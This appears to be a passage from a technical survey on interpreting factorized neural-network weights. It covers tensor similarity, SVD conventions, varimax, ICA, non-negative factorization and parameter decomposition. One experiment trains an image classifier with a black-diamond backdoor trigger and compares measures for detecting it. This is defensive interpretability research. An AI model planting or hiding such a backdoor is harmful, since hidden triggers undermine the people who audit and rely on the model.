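2. Take the inner product of the two functions, defined as the average of f(x)·g(x) when the entries of x are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Without biases, this average equals Σᵢ [2 tr(SᵢSᵢ′) + tr(Sᵢ) tr(Sᵢ′)], so no sampling is necessary.
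3. Divide by the lengths of f and g, which come from the same formula. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The section on bilinear layers described two equivalent layers, one with two square units and one with a square and a product. The cosine similarity is 0.20 between their stored weights and 0.71 between their tensors before symmetrizing. Their tensor similarity is exactly 1.

A similarity of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other on every input, because two vectors have a cosine of 1 only if they point in the same direction (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Two classifiers with similarity 1 therefore always choose the same class, although the multiple can change how confident their predicted probabilities are.

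### Computing it layer by layer

Stacking layers makes the full tensor too large to write down. Four bilinear layers with 64 inputs compute polynomials of degree 16, whose tensor has 64¹⁶ entries per output, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid forming it by passing a small matrix M from layer to layer, in which each entry is the inner product of one unit of the first network with one unit of the second. M starts as the identity. If primes mark the second network's weights, each layer replaces M by

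D[(LML′ᵀ) ⊙ (RMR′ᵀ) + (LMR′ᵀ) ⊙ (RML′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ.

The second term appears because swapping L and R does not change the function. After the last layer, the inner product is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. For a single layer, this gives the first of the two Gaussian terms, 2 tr(SᵢSᵢ′), summed over the outputs.

This shortcut weakens the guarantee for deep networks because it symmetrizes each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both return x₁²x₂². But in the first layer, the inner product of x₁x₂ with either square is zero, so M becomes zero and the computed similarity is 0. A similarity of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a lower value doesn't prove that they differ.

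### Four experiments

The first three experiments use networks with a single bilinear layer, so this weakness does not affect them. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained their house-number classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s so that the model forgot them, and added them back. In the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9, the model that had forgotten the digit resembled the earlier models that had not yet learned it. The corresponding parts for the other digits hardly changed. Cosine similarity of the weights and a standard comparison of the outputs showed the same changes much more weakly.

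They also trained a second model from a different random start, took its tensor after it had learned the digit 9, and subtracted its tensor from before. The similarity between this difference and the first model's checkpoints fell when the first model forgot the digit and recovered when that model relearned the digit. This is stronger evidence that the measure works across training runs, whose factors need not correspond.

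In the second experiment, a layer with 64 hidden units learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The model memorized its training examples almost immediately, and much later its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed that the function kept changing after the jump. The loss also showed this, since it kept falling, but accuracy did not.

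In the third experiment, the classifier learned the black-diamond backdoor, with a 96% success rate and 81% test accuracy on clean images. The table gives the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means a clearer separation.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
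| Cosine of the stored weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images, though its advantage over the simple cosine is modest unless the comparison is restricted to the output for 9. An auditor who did not know that 9 was the target could compute the similarity for each of the ten outputs separately. They would still need a trusted earlier checkpoint and a way to distinguish a backdoor from the effects of ordinary training.

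The fourth experiment used a small language model with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Its attention layers use the product of two score patterns in place of softmax. Across 101 checkpoints from training on about 3.9 billion tokens, tensor similarity divided training into several blocks with sharp transitions, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nobody has yet explained what changed at those transitions. Because the model has two layers, some of the apparent changes could reflect different ways of computing similar functions.

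### The price of invariance

Tensor similarity requires layers that only multiply and add, which excludes most leading models, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge.

The Gaussian weighting is also a choice. The functions x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 0 under the plain inner product of their symmetrized tensors. Under Gaussian weighting their similarity is 1/3, which is positive because neither function is ever negative. For single layers, the similarity is exactly 1 under one weighting whenever it is exactly 1 under the other, but values below 1 can differ.

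To test how much the weighting matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. In eight of them, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9. In the ninth, where the last number was always −10, it was 0.61. The model never needed to choose that position, so many of its weights had little effect on the outputs but still affected the tensor. Real images and text also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a low tensor similarity may reflect differences that never appear in use. Sensitivity to such differences helps in finding backdoors, because a trigger is usually absent from ordinary data.

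An invariant also doesn't divide a layer into parts. Tensor similarity can examine one output at a time because each output has a fixed meaning, such as the digit 9, but the internal coordinates of a factorized layer have no fixed meanings. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments give more thorough evidence for detecting changes than for identifying which components caused them. To single out parts inside a layer, a researcher has to add a rule for selecting factors or an assumption about their properties.

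## Fixing the factors by convention

A convention selects one set of factors from each orbit, using a rule that every layer can satisfy. Researchers who apply the same rule to equivalent factors get the same arrays, apart from any freedom the rule leaves. Applying a convention requires no assumption about the layer that could turn out to be false, so the coordinates it selects need not correspond to separate parts of the layer's computation.

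### Balanced factors

The simplest rule for W = BA rescales the two factors by a single number until they have equal size, which removes one of the r² dimensions of freedom. A stronger rule requires balanced factors, for which BᵀB = AAᵀ. If B and A have full rank, this leaves only the rotations and reflections in O(r):

1. Let P = BᵀB = AAᵀ, and suppose that BG and G⁻¹A are balanced too. Then GᵀPG = G⁻¹PG⁻ᵀ.
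2. Multiplying by G on the left and Gᵀ on the right gives MPM = P, where M = GGᵀ.
3. The square of P^½MP^½ is therefore P². A symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has only one square root of the same kind, so P^½MP^½ = P.
4. It follows that M = I, so G is in O(r).

With r = 16, balancing reduces the freedom from 256 dimensions to 120. Balanced factors also have the smallest sum of squared entries among factors with the same product. For diag(2, 1), the sum is 7 with the factors I and diag(2, 1), and 6 with two copies of diag(1.414, 1). Training can bring factors close to balance even when no convention requires it.

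### Ordered singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal with the singular values in decreasing order. Setting B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ gives balanced factors with BᵀB = AAᵀ = Σ. The only remaining freedom is a rotation or reflection G with GᵀΣG = Σ, which means that G commutes with Σ.

If the singular values all differ, G is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1. The only remaining freedom is to flip the sign of a column of B together with the matching row of A, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions of the factors when r = 16. If k singular values are equal, any k × k orthogonal matrix can mix their k coordinates. For the identity matrix, all the singular values are equal, so every orthonormal basis gives a valid SVD.

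Exact ties between singular values occur in idealized models. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) analyses an output-value matrix built from n by n blocks, in which two singular values each occur n − 1 times. The paper's formulas for the corresponding singular vectors give one of infinitely many valid choices.

### Tensor trains and Tucker layers

For a tensor train, we can make the factors orthonormal one at a time:

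1. Flatten the first factor into a matrix with the link as its column index, and write it as QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is a square matrix.
2. Keep Q as the new first factor and multiply R into the next factor.
3. Flatten that factor with its left link and outer index together as rows, and repeat until the last factor has absorbed everything left over.

Each link of size r can still be transformed by any orthogonal matrix in O(r). In the earlier train with two links of size 16, this reduces the redundant dimensions from 512 to 240. A second pass, from right to left, can use an SVD at each link to align its coordinates with the singular vectors of the full weight split at that link. Only signs then remain free, unless some singular values are equal. A ring has no such form, because cutting one link doesn't separate it into two pieces.

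In the two-state machine from the section on tensor trains, the singular values at each link are equal, so after rescaling this convention accepts both the version that tracks a state and the one that doesn't.

For a Tucker layer, the higher-order SVD flattens the full weight into three matrices, one for each outer index. It uses their left singular vectors as the columns of U, V and Z, and applies the transposes of U, V and Z to the full weight to get the core. Different slices of the core along the same index are perpendicular, and their norms are the singular values of the corresponding flattening. The core is usually not diagonal, so a column of U can still interact with many columns of V and Z. Dropping the smallest directions doesn't give the best approximation with smaller internal indices, although for three indices the error is at most √3 times the smallest possible.

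A higher-order SVD can leave more freedom than the tensor itself has. The tensor e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂ has only one CP decomposition into two terms, up to scale and order. But both singular values of every flattening are 1, so any rotation of the axes also gives a valid higher-order SVD. One such rotation gives a core with four nonzero entries instead of two. A unique CP decomposition needs only a rule for scale and order, such as giving the vectors in each term equal length and listing the terms by size.

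| Rule | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Equal sizes for B and A | r² − 1 dimensions |
| Balanced B and A | O(r) |
| SVD | signs, and O(k) for every k equal singular values |
| Orthonormal tensor train | O(r) for each link of size r |
| Train with an SVD at each link | as for the SVD, at each link |
| Higher-order SVD | as for the SVD, for each flattening |
| CP with equal lengths and ordered terms | pairs of signs within a term, and the order of terms of equal size |

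### When noise chooses the vectors

Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble as exact ties. The singular vectors of diag(1 + g, 1) are the coordinate axes. Changing both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 rotates these vectors by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 0.02/g.

| Gap g between the singular values | Rotation of the singular vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 31.7° |
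| 0.001 | 43.6° |

The change to the matrix is the same size in every row. When the gap is 0.001, this change turns two separate channels into an almost equal mixture of both.

Weight matrices have many singular values close together. If 64 singular values were evenly spaced on a log scale and spanned a factor of ten, each would be only 3.7% larger than the next. At that spacing, rounding the weights wouldn't change the singular vectors much, but a little more training could rotate individual vectors considerably.

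In a larger matrix, the plane spanned by two such vectors is much more stable than either vector, as long as their singular values are far from all the others. A researcher can therefore report the plane and treat the axes within it as arbitrary. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a method that learns quadratic features from a model's activations. The method recovers a stable subspace, although the individual directions vary.

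### Parts that are not perpendicular

Suppose a layer computes W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where all four vectors are unit vectors, v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, and u₁ and u₂ are 60 degrees apart. We could describe W as two channels, one from v₁ to u₁ and one from v₂ to u₂. The SVD instead gives the following terms.

| Singular value | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.225 | (v₁ + v₂)/√2 | u₁ + u₂, rescaled to length one |
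| 0.707 | (v₁ − v₂)/√2 | u₁ − u₂ |

Both terms mix the two channels equally. Because the singular values are far apart, repeating the analysis on slightly different weights would give nearly the same mixture.

If the first channel is three times as strong, the SVD recovers it much better. The leading term is 10.3° from v₁ and 2.9° from u₁. But the other term's output direction must be perpendicular to the leading term's, so it is 32.9° from u₂.

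With ten equally strong channels whose output directions are all 60 degrees apart, the largest singular value is 2.35 and the other nine are all 0.71. The leading output direction is the average of the ten channels' directions, but the remaining nine singular directions can be rotated among themselves because their singular values are equal, so the SVD doesn't recover the individual channels.

The two singular terms add up to the same matrix as u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, so a researcher cannot tell from W alone that the latter are the right parts. To prefer the 60-degree version, the researcher needs other evidence, for example that v₁ and v₂ respond to different known features.

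### Units and inner products

The input and output units affect the singular vectors as well as the singular values, because rescaling a coordinate changes which vectors are perpendicular. In the 60-degree example, let u₁ point along the first output axis. The leading input direction is 45° from v₂. If we double the scale of the second output, that angle falls to 12°, although the input units have not changed.

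If we measure outputs by an inner product that makes u₁ and u₂ perpendicular and gives them lengths 2 and 1, the SVD returns the two original channels. More generally, we can make the SVD return any decomposition of a rank-r matrix into r outer products by choosing inner products that make the vectors on each side perpendicular and give the terms different sizes. The SVD is therefore unique only once the inner products are fixed.

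Real models contain many arbitrary scales. A transformer often multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before a layer, and an analyst can absorb the gains into the layer's weights or keep them separate. Both versions compute the same function, but their weight matrices have different singular vectors. Biases involve a similar choice. *Beyond Components* appends a constant 1 to the input and stores the bias as an extra part of the matrix before applying the SVD. Appending 10 and dividing the bias by 10 would give the same outputs but different singular vectors.

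### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

Pearce and colleagues apply a convention of this kind to bilinear layers. They choose a direction p in the output space, for example the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and add up the layer's symmetrized matrices Sᵢ with weights pᵢ. The result is a single symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λₖ and perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ, and the layer's output along p is

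Σₖ λₖ(vₖ·x)².

The function determines this matrix, so the choice of hidden units doesn't affect it. If the eigenvalues are all different, only the sign of each vₖ is free, and squaring removes its effect on the output.

In classifiers of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits, and in classifiers of clothing they look like edges. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per class are large. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. These patterns depend on adding noise to the inputs during training. When Pearce and colleagues trained models without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels.

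The leading eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (angles of 37° to 26°). The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) searched for the best match to each eigenvector and found similarities of around 0.9 between models with 300 internal dimensions, but only 0.5 to 0.6 when one of them had 30. Random directions would have similarities near zero. But images of centred digits have a lot in common, so the similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a more informative baseline.

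The eigenvectors also depend on the choice of inner product. Pearce and colleagues compute them after an embedding matrix E has transformed the image, then project them back onto the pixels. Replacing E with GE, for an invertible matrix G, and adjusting L and R to compensate leaves the classifier unchanged, but it can change which vectors are perpendicular and therefore change the eigenvectors. The agreement between runs suggests that training produced similar coordinates each time, up to rotation. Multiplying E into the layer and computing the eigenvectors directly over pixels would remove the dependence on G.

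A test with a known answer gives stronger evidence than how the images look. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to decide whether an image resembled a hidden target or its negative. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector reproduced the target. This task suits the method particularly well, because a squared inner product has the same value for an image and its negative.

Multiplying two different features suits it less well. If a and b are perpendicular vectors of length one, then

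(a·x)(b·x) = ½(s·x)² − ½(t·x)², where s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2.

The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two features, so neither feature appears alone. Pearce and colleagues found a case like this in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a negation such as "not" is combined with a negative sentiment, and its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. They could interpret the circuit because they already had separate input features from sparse autoencoders to project onto the two eigenvectors. They state that they picked this example by hand.

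A broader test used the output features of sparse autoencoders in three language models. When a feature was active, an approximation from one eigenvector correlated with its activation at about 0.65 on average. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend on the autoencoder as well as the layer. In another experiment, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15.

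When no output direction is chosen in advance, Pearce and colleagues flatten the weight tensor into a matrix and apply an SVD to find the leading output directions. For digits, the strongest direction separates 1, 4 and 7, which have prominent vertical lines, from digits with horizontal lines, especially 5. They judge these directions no easier to interpret than the digits themselves. They also expect perpendicular eigenvectors to become less interpretable when many eigenvalues are large.

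Pearce and colleagues also obtained bilinear layers without training from scratch, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes such training as necessary. They gradually removed the nonlinear gate from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the gate and received the same amount of training.

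Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, keep a nonlinear gate but design it so that the weights' eigenvectors still resemble those of a bilinear layer. The leading eigenvectors have a similarity of 0.95 with the bilinear ones, and the lowest similarity is 0.5. They chose the gate's settings partly because those settings gave the most interpretable eigenvectors, then judged the resulting images by eye. With the gate, the eigenvectors no longer give an exact formula for the output.

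### Orthogonalizing a deep bilinear network

Applying eigenvectors separately to each layer ignores what later layers do with the result. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, extend the orthonormal form of a tensor train to a stack of bilinear layers. Because each layer uses its input twice, the unfolded network is a branching tree in which the same weights occur many times. Their method has three steps:

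1. Starting at the input, make each layer's flattened weights orthonormal and move the remaining matrix into the next layer.
2. At every link between layers, compute the inner products between the contributions of different coordinates to the whole network's tensor. Use the eigenvectors of this matrix as the new coordinates.
3. Remove the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues.

The first two steps leave the function unchanged. The third changes it, but Dooms and colleagues bound the relative error in the network's tensor. They do not yet have a corresponding bound on the loss.

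They tested the method on a three-layer house-number classifier with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the coordinates did not reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only slightly. They also measured the effective number of dimensions at each link, a count that gives less weight to weak directions.

| Link | SVD of each layer separately | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
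| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The classifier may need more than two to thirteen coordinates per link, despite these low values. Removing 70% of the embedding's 256 dimensions still leaves about 77, and many weak directions may matter for accuracy.

In the first two layers, interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the size of the weights, though this percentage depends partly on the constant's scale. These layers therefore mostly add their inputs instead of multiplying them. Dooms and colleagues used this near-linearity to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they resembled digits. The bilinear network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth.

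### Singular vectors of transformer weights

Millidge and Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, popularized a simple way of reading transformer weights. They computed singular vectors of attention and feedforward matrices and used the unembedding matrix to list the tokens each vector promotes. The tokens in a list often formed a recognizable group.

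Brown, commenting on that work, reported that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable in vision models. In the image classifier VGG-16, it tended to encode a texture like fur, which many classes share. We would expect this if a layer had many channels with similar output directions, since the leading direction would be close to their average.

Later work has extended the method to other models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the value-output products of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and treats each pair of singular vectors as a direction that a head reads and one that it writes. Using the whole product avoids the head's internal gauge freedom. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the SVD to feedforward weights and describes the perpendicular rank-one parts as a natural decomposition. But the SVD gives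 perpendicular parts even for a random matrix, so their existence is not evidence about what the network has learned.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the distribution expected from random initialization. Some types of matrices depart strongly from this distribution, while others stay close to it. The departures occur among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and the corresponding singular vectors overlap with the main directions of variation in the activations. Singular values therefore don't reliably rank directions by importance. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) similarly warns that activations typically span all dimensions, so methods based only on low rank can miss much of their structure.

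In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut each weight matrix into groups of columns and apply an SVD to each group. They tested seven matrices in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and report that all 182 passed, but they wrote the criteria themselves, and their software tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best passing result. The steering test adds a direction to the model and compares the effect with a prediction. It required a rank correlation or an overlap of only 0.05, and they waived it for the first six layers. Two kinds of matrices failed in their original form and passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with maps estimated from activations or built from several matrices.

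The comparison with the ordinary SVD is more informative than the pass rate. In layer 12, directions from the tiled version captured 12.2 percentage points more of the feedforward layer's output energy on real text than random directions did, while directions from the SVD of the whole matrix captured only 1.5 points more. So the strongest directions in the weights were not the ones that carried the most output energy on real text. But grouping columns introduces another arbitrary choice, because reordering a feedforward layer's neurons changes the groups without changing the function. For attention, decomposing O alone also makes the result depend on the gauge of VO.

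### Bases computed from activations

We can use data to choose the inner product. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose looking for a representation of a network that stays the same under parameter changes that don't affect the network's behaviour. They identify extra freedom in trained networks when activations are linearly dependent, when gradients are linearly dependent, or when several ReLUs switch on for the same data.

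Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turn this idea into a practical method. It works backwards from the last layer, in two stages:

1. Centre the activations, find their principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance), drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute how the next layer's features change with each of these coordinates across the data. Apply an SVD to the resulting table of derivatives, rotate to its singular vectors, drop directions with no effect, and rescale the others by their singular values.

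The first stage reduces the gauge freedom of an internal space to a rotation, and the second removes the rotation if the singular values are distinct. For a product W = BA whose inputs have covariance C, the result amounts to an SVD of WC^½, once we fix an inner product for the outputs. For example, if W = diag(2, 1) and the inputs are uncorrelated with standard deviations 0.1 and 1, then WC^½ = diag(0.2, 1), so the second channel comes first even though its weight is smaller.

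Bushnaq and colleagues compared this basis with ordinary principal components. In the middle layers of five small transformers trained on modular addition, principal components gave about 14 features that were irrelevant to the output, and the new basis gave three. The new features were not consistently easier to interpret. Connections were sparser across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feedforward layer in only three.

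The method did better on small image classifiers, where connections between features were sparser in every layer of all five networks. In each layer, it isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles. The label explained only 54% of the variance in that direction, but setting each activation to the average for the correct label raised the classifier's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is causal evidence that the direction represents at least part of the distinction.

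The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked position in the text, but principal components did too. Other directions, selected at random, were not particularly interpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. They conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

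One possible reason is the method's assumption that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions, which Bushnaq and colleagues set out to test. If a layer represents more, no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate.

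## Constraints that assume something about the factors

A constraint such as "the factors contain no negative numbers" can be false of a layer, unlike the convention of using the singular value decomposition, which every matrix has. If the constraint is false, there may be no exact factorization that satisfies it, as with any W that has a negative entry. There may also be exactly one pair of factors that satisfies it, but not the pair that produced W. This second failure is harder to notice because the researcher still gets a single, exact factorization.

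### Factor rotation and varimax

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks. Suppose n students answer d exam questions. Factor analysis approximates the n × d table of results by a product of two matrices, one with k scores per student and one with k loadings per question. If we rotate the scores and adjust the loadings to compensate, the fit doesn't change, so one analyst may report linguistic and mathematical ability while another reports two mixtures of them. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace this objection to factor analysis back to Charles Spearman. They also cite Anderson and Rubin (1956), who showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve).

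Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, is the most popular way to choose a rotation. It starts from a matrix with orthonormal columns and maximizes the variance of the squared entries within each column. Since rotation keeps the columns orthonormal, this amounts to maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of all entries. That sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.707, 0.707), so varimax favours a few large entries over many moderate ones.

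Varimax is only a convention when used this way. Rohe and Zeng argue that it also recovers the true factors if those factors are independent and heavy-tailed. They measure how heavy the tails are by the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has κ = 3, and heavy-tailed variables have κ > 3.

We can see why this matters with two independent factors that have mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ. After a rotation by θ, the kurtoses of the two new coordinates add up to

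6 + 2(κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

If κ is above 3, the sum is largest at θ = 0, so varimax returns the original factors. If κ = 3, every angle gives the same value. If κ is below 3, the sum is largest at θ = 45°. For two factors spread uniformly over an interval (κ = 1.8), varimax therefore has a unique solution, but it returns equal mixtures of the two factors instead of the originals.

Sparse factors satisfy the condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. This explains why looking for streaks in scatter plots worked for psychologists, because streaks along the axes indicate sparse factors. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, the principal components formed slanted streaks, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

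The method needs more data as the factors approach a Gaussian distribution. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size with a term proportional to 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the factors' kurtosis and 3 is its Gaussian value. Halving the difference between them quadruples that term. It is unclear whether that much data is necessary.

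### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) also works for light-tailed factors. It assumes that the data are x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of s, called sources, are independent. If we transform the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, only a rotation remains unknown. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

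By the identifiability theorem, the columns of A are unique up to scale, sign and order if at most one source is Gaussian. The table shows how far the kurtosis is from 3 in a direction at angle θ from the first of two sources. A heavy-tailed source here has κ = 6.

| θ | Both heavy-tailed | Second source Gaussian | Both Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 2.25 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
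| 90° | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The sources can be identified only if at most one is Gaussian, because two Gaussian sources can be rotated into each other without changing the distribution of the data. A single Gaussian source can still be identified because it must be perpendicular to all the others.

For a layer W = BA, a researcher could apply ICA to the internal vectors Ax over a large set of texts. This assumes that the layer's features are independent, which is doubtful for language because, for example, legal vocabulary and long sentences tend to occur together. ICA in this form always returns uncorrelated coordinates, so it cannot recover two correlated features, no matter how much data the researcher uses.

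### Non-negative factors

Non-negativity rules out many gauge transformations, but usually not all of them. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a continuous family of non-negative factorizations, three of which are shown in the table.

| Rows of B | Rows of A |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2) |
| (1, 0.25), (0.25, 1) | (1.867, 0.533), (0.533, 1.867) |
| (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |

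Lan, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling*, say that making the feature matrix of a Tucker model non-negative eliminates rotational ambiguity. Non-negativity alone cannot do this. If all the features are positive, a small enough rotation keeps them positive, and applying the inverse rotation to the core leaves the tensor unchanged.

Separability is a stronger assumption. B is separable if each of its columns has a row where only that column is nonzero. The corresponding rows of W are multiples of the rows of A, and every other row of W is a non-negative combination of them. If A has full rank, its rows are the extreme directions of the cone spanned by the rows of W, so they are unique up to scale and order.

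Assuming that B is separable selects the first line of the table, while assuming that each row of A has a column to itself selects the last line. Each assumption gives a unique answer, but the two answers contradict each other, and both are wrong if the second line produced W.

If both factors are separable, the non-negative factorization BA is unique among those of the same size, up to rescaling and reordering the components. Suppose BG and G⁻¹A are also non-negative. For each column of B, separability guarantees a row of B whose only nonzero entry is in that column, so every row of G must be non-negative. Similarly, for each row of A there is a column of A whose only nonzero entry is in that row, so G⁻¹ must be non-negative too. An invertible non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only rescale and reorder the components.

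A weaker condition, sufficient scattering, is enough. If we rescale each row of B to sum to 1, the rows become points in a simplex, which is a triangle for r = 3. Separability requires a point at every corner. B is sufficiently scattered if the convex hull of the points contains the largest ball that fits in the simplex, and the hull's boundary touches this ball only where the simplex's boundary does. For example, B satisfies this condition if its rows are the six orderings of (3, 1, 0), even though none of the points is at a corner, but not if its rows are the six orderings of (3, 2, 0).

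If the rows of B and the columns of A are both sufficiently scattered, the non-negative factorization is unique up to scale and order:

1. Suppose BG and G⁻¹A are non-negative. The condition on B implies that no column of G is longer than the sum of its entries, and the condition on A implies the same for the rows of G⁻¹.
2. Let sₖ be the sum of column k of G and tₖ the sum of row k of G⁻¹. A determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the columns or rows, so 1 = |det G|·|det G⁻¹| is at most the product of all the sₖtₖ.
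3. The numbers sₖtₖ add up to the sum of the entries of GG⁻¹ = I, which is r. Their average is 1, so their product is at most 1.
4. All these inequalities must therefore be equalities. Each column of G is exactly as long as the sum of its entries, and the condition on where the hull touches the ball allows this only for columns with a single nonzero entry.

Trained weights usually have both signs, so an engineer who wants to use these theorems would normally have to impose non-negativity during training.

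### Zeros in known and unknown places

Suppose we know that certain entries of B are zero, and BG has zeros in the same places. If the rows of B in which column k must be zero have rank r − 1, the only vectors they send to zero are multiples of the k-th coordinate vector, so column k of G can only rescale column k of B. If this holds for every k, only the scale of each column remains free.

Each column needs at least r − 1 zeros for this, but that many can be just a convention. If the top r × r block of B is invertible, multiplying B on the right by the inverse of that block turns the block into the identity matrix. With r = 16, this gives every column 15 zeros in almost any layer. Any zeros beyond these are a real assumption, which we can test by checking whether they also appear in BG.

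If we do not know where the zeros are, we can look for the version of B with the fewest nonzero entries. This version is unique up to scale and order if every linear combination of two or more of its columns, with nonzero coefficients, has more nonzero entries than each of the columns it combines. Any other version has the form BG with G invertible, so we can match each new column with a different old column that it uses with a nonzero coefficient. Each new column then has at least as many nonzero entries as its match, and exactly as many only if it is a multiple of that match.

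The columns (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) meet this condition, since every mixture of them has at least four nonzero entries. The columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) fail it because their difference (1, 0, −1) is equally sparse. If the true columns are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the sparsest version is unique, but it wrongly replaces the second column with (0, 0, 0, 1).

### Parameter decomposition

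Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix of a trained network as a sum of simple terms and assumes that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The sparsity assumption therefore applies to how the weights are used rather than to their entries.

This assumption can help with the last section's two-channel layer, whose output directions are 60 degrees apart. If each input lies along either v₁ or v₂, the terms u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ are each needed on only some inputs, while both singular terms are needed on all of them. The assumption therefore selects the original channels, which the SVD could not recover. If every input contains both v₁ and v₂, the assumption does not favor the original channels.

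*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes three versions of the method. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for low-rank components that add up to the network's weights. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from 2025, restricts the components to rank one and identifies which ones matter by removing them at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from 2026, also searches for the most damaging removals.

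SPD and VPD allow more terms than the rank of the matrix. For each input, a separate network gives each term an importance between 0 and 1. Both methods then multiply each term by a number between its importance and 1, and penalize any change in the original network's output. A second penalty keeps the importances low.

The network must tolerate removing any combination of the unimportant terms, not only all of them at once. Otherwise the decomposition could include two huge terms that cancel each other and count both as unimportant. Removing random combinations exposes such pairs, because removing only one of the two terms would change the output.

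### What rank-one terms leave free

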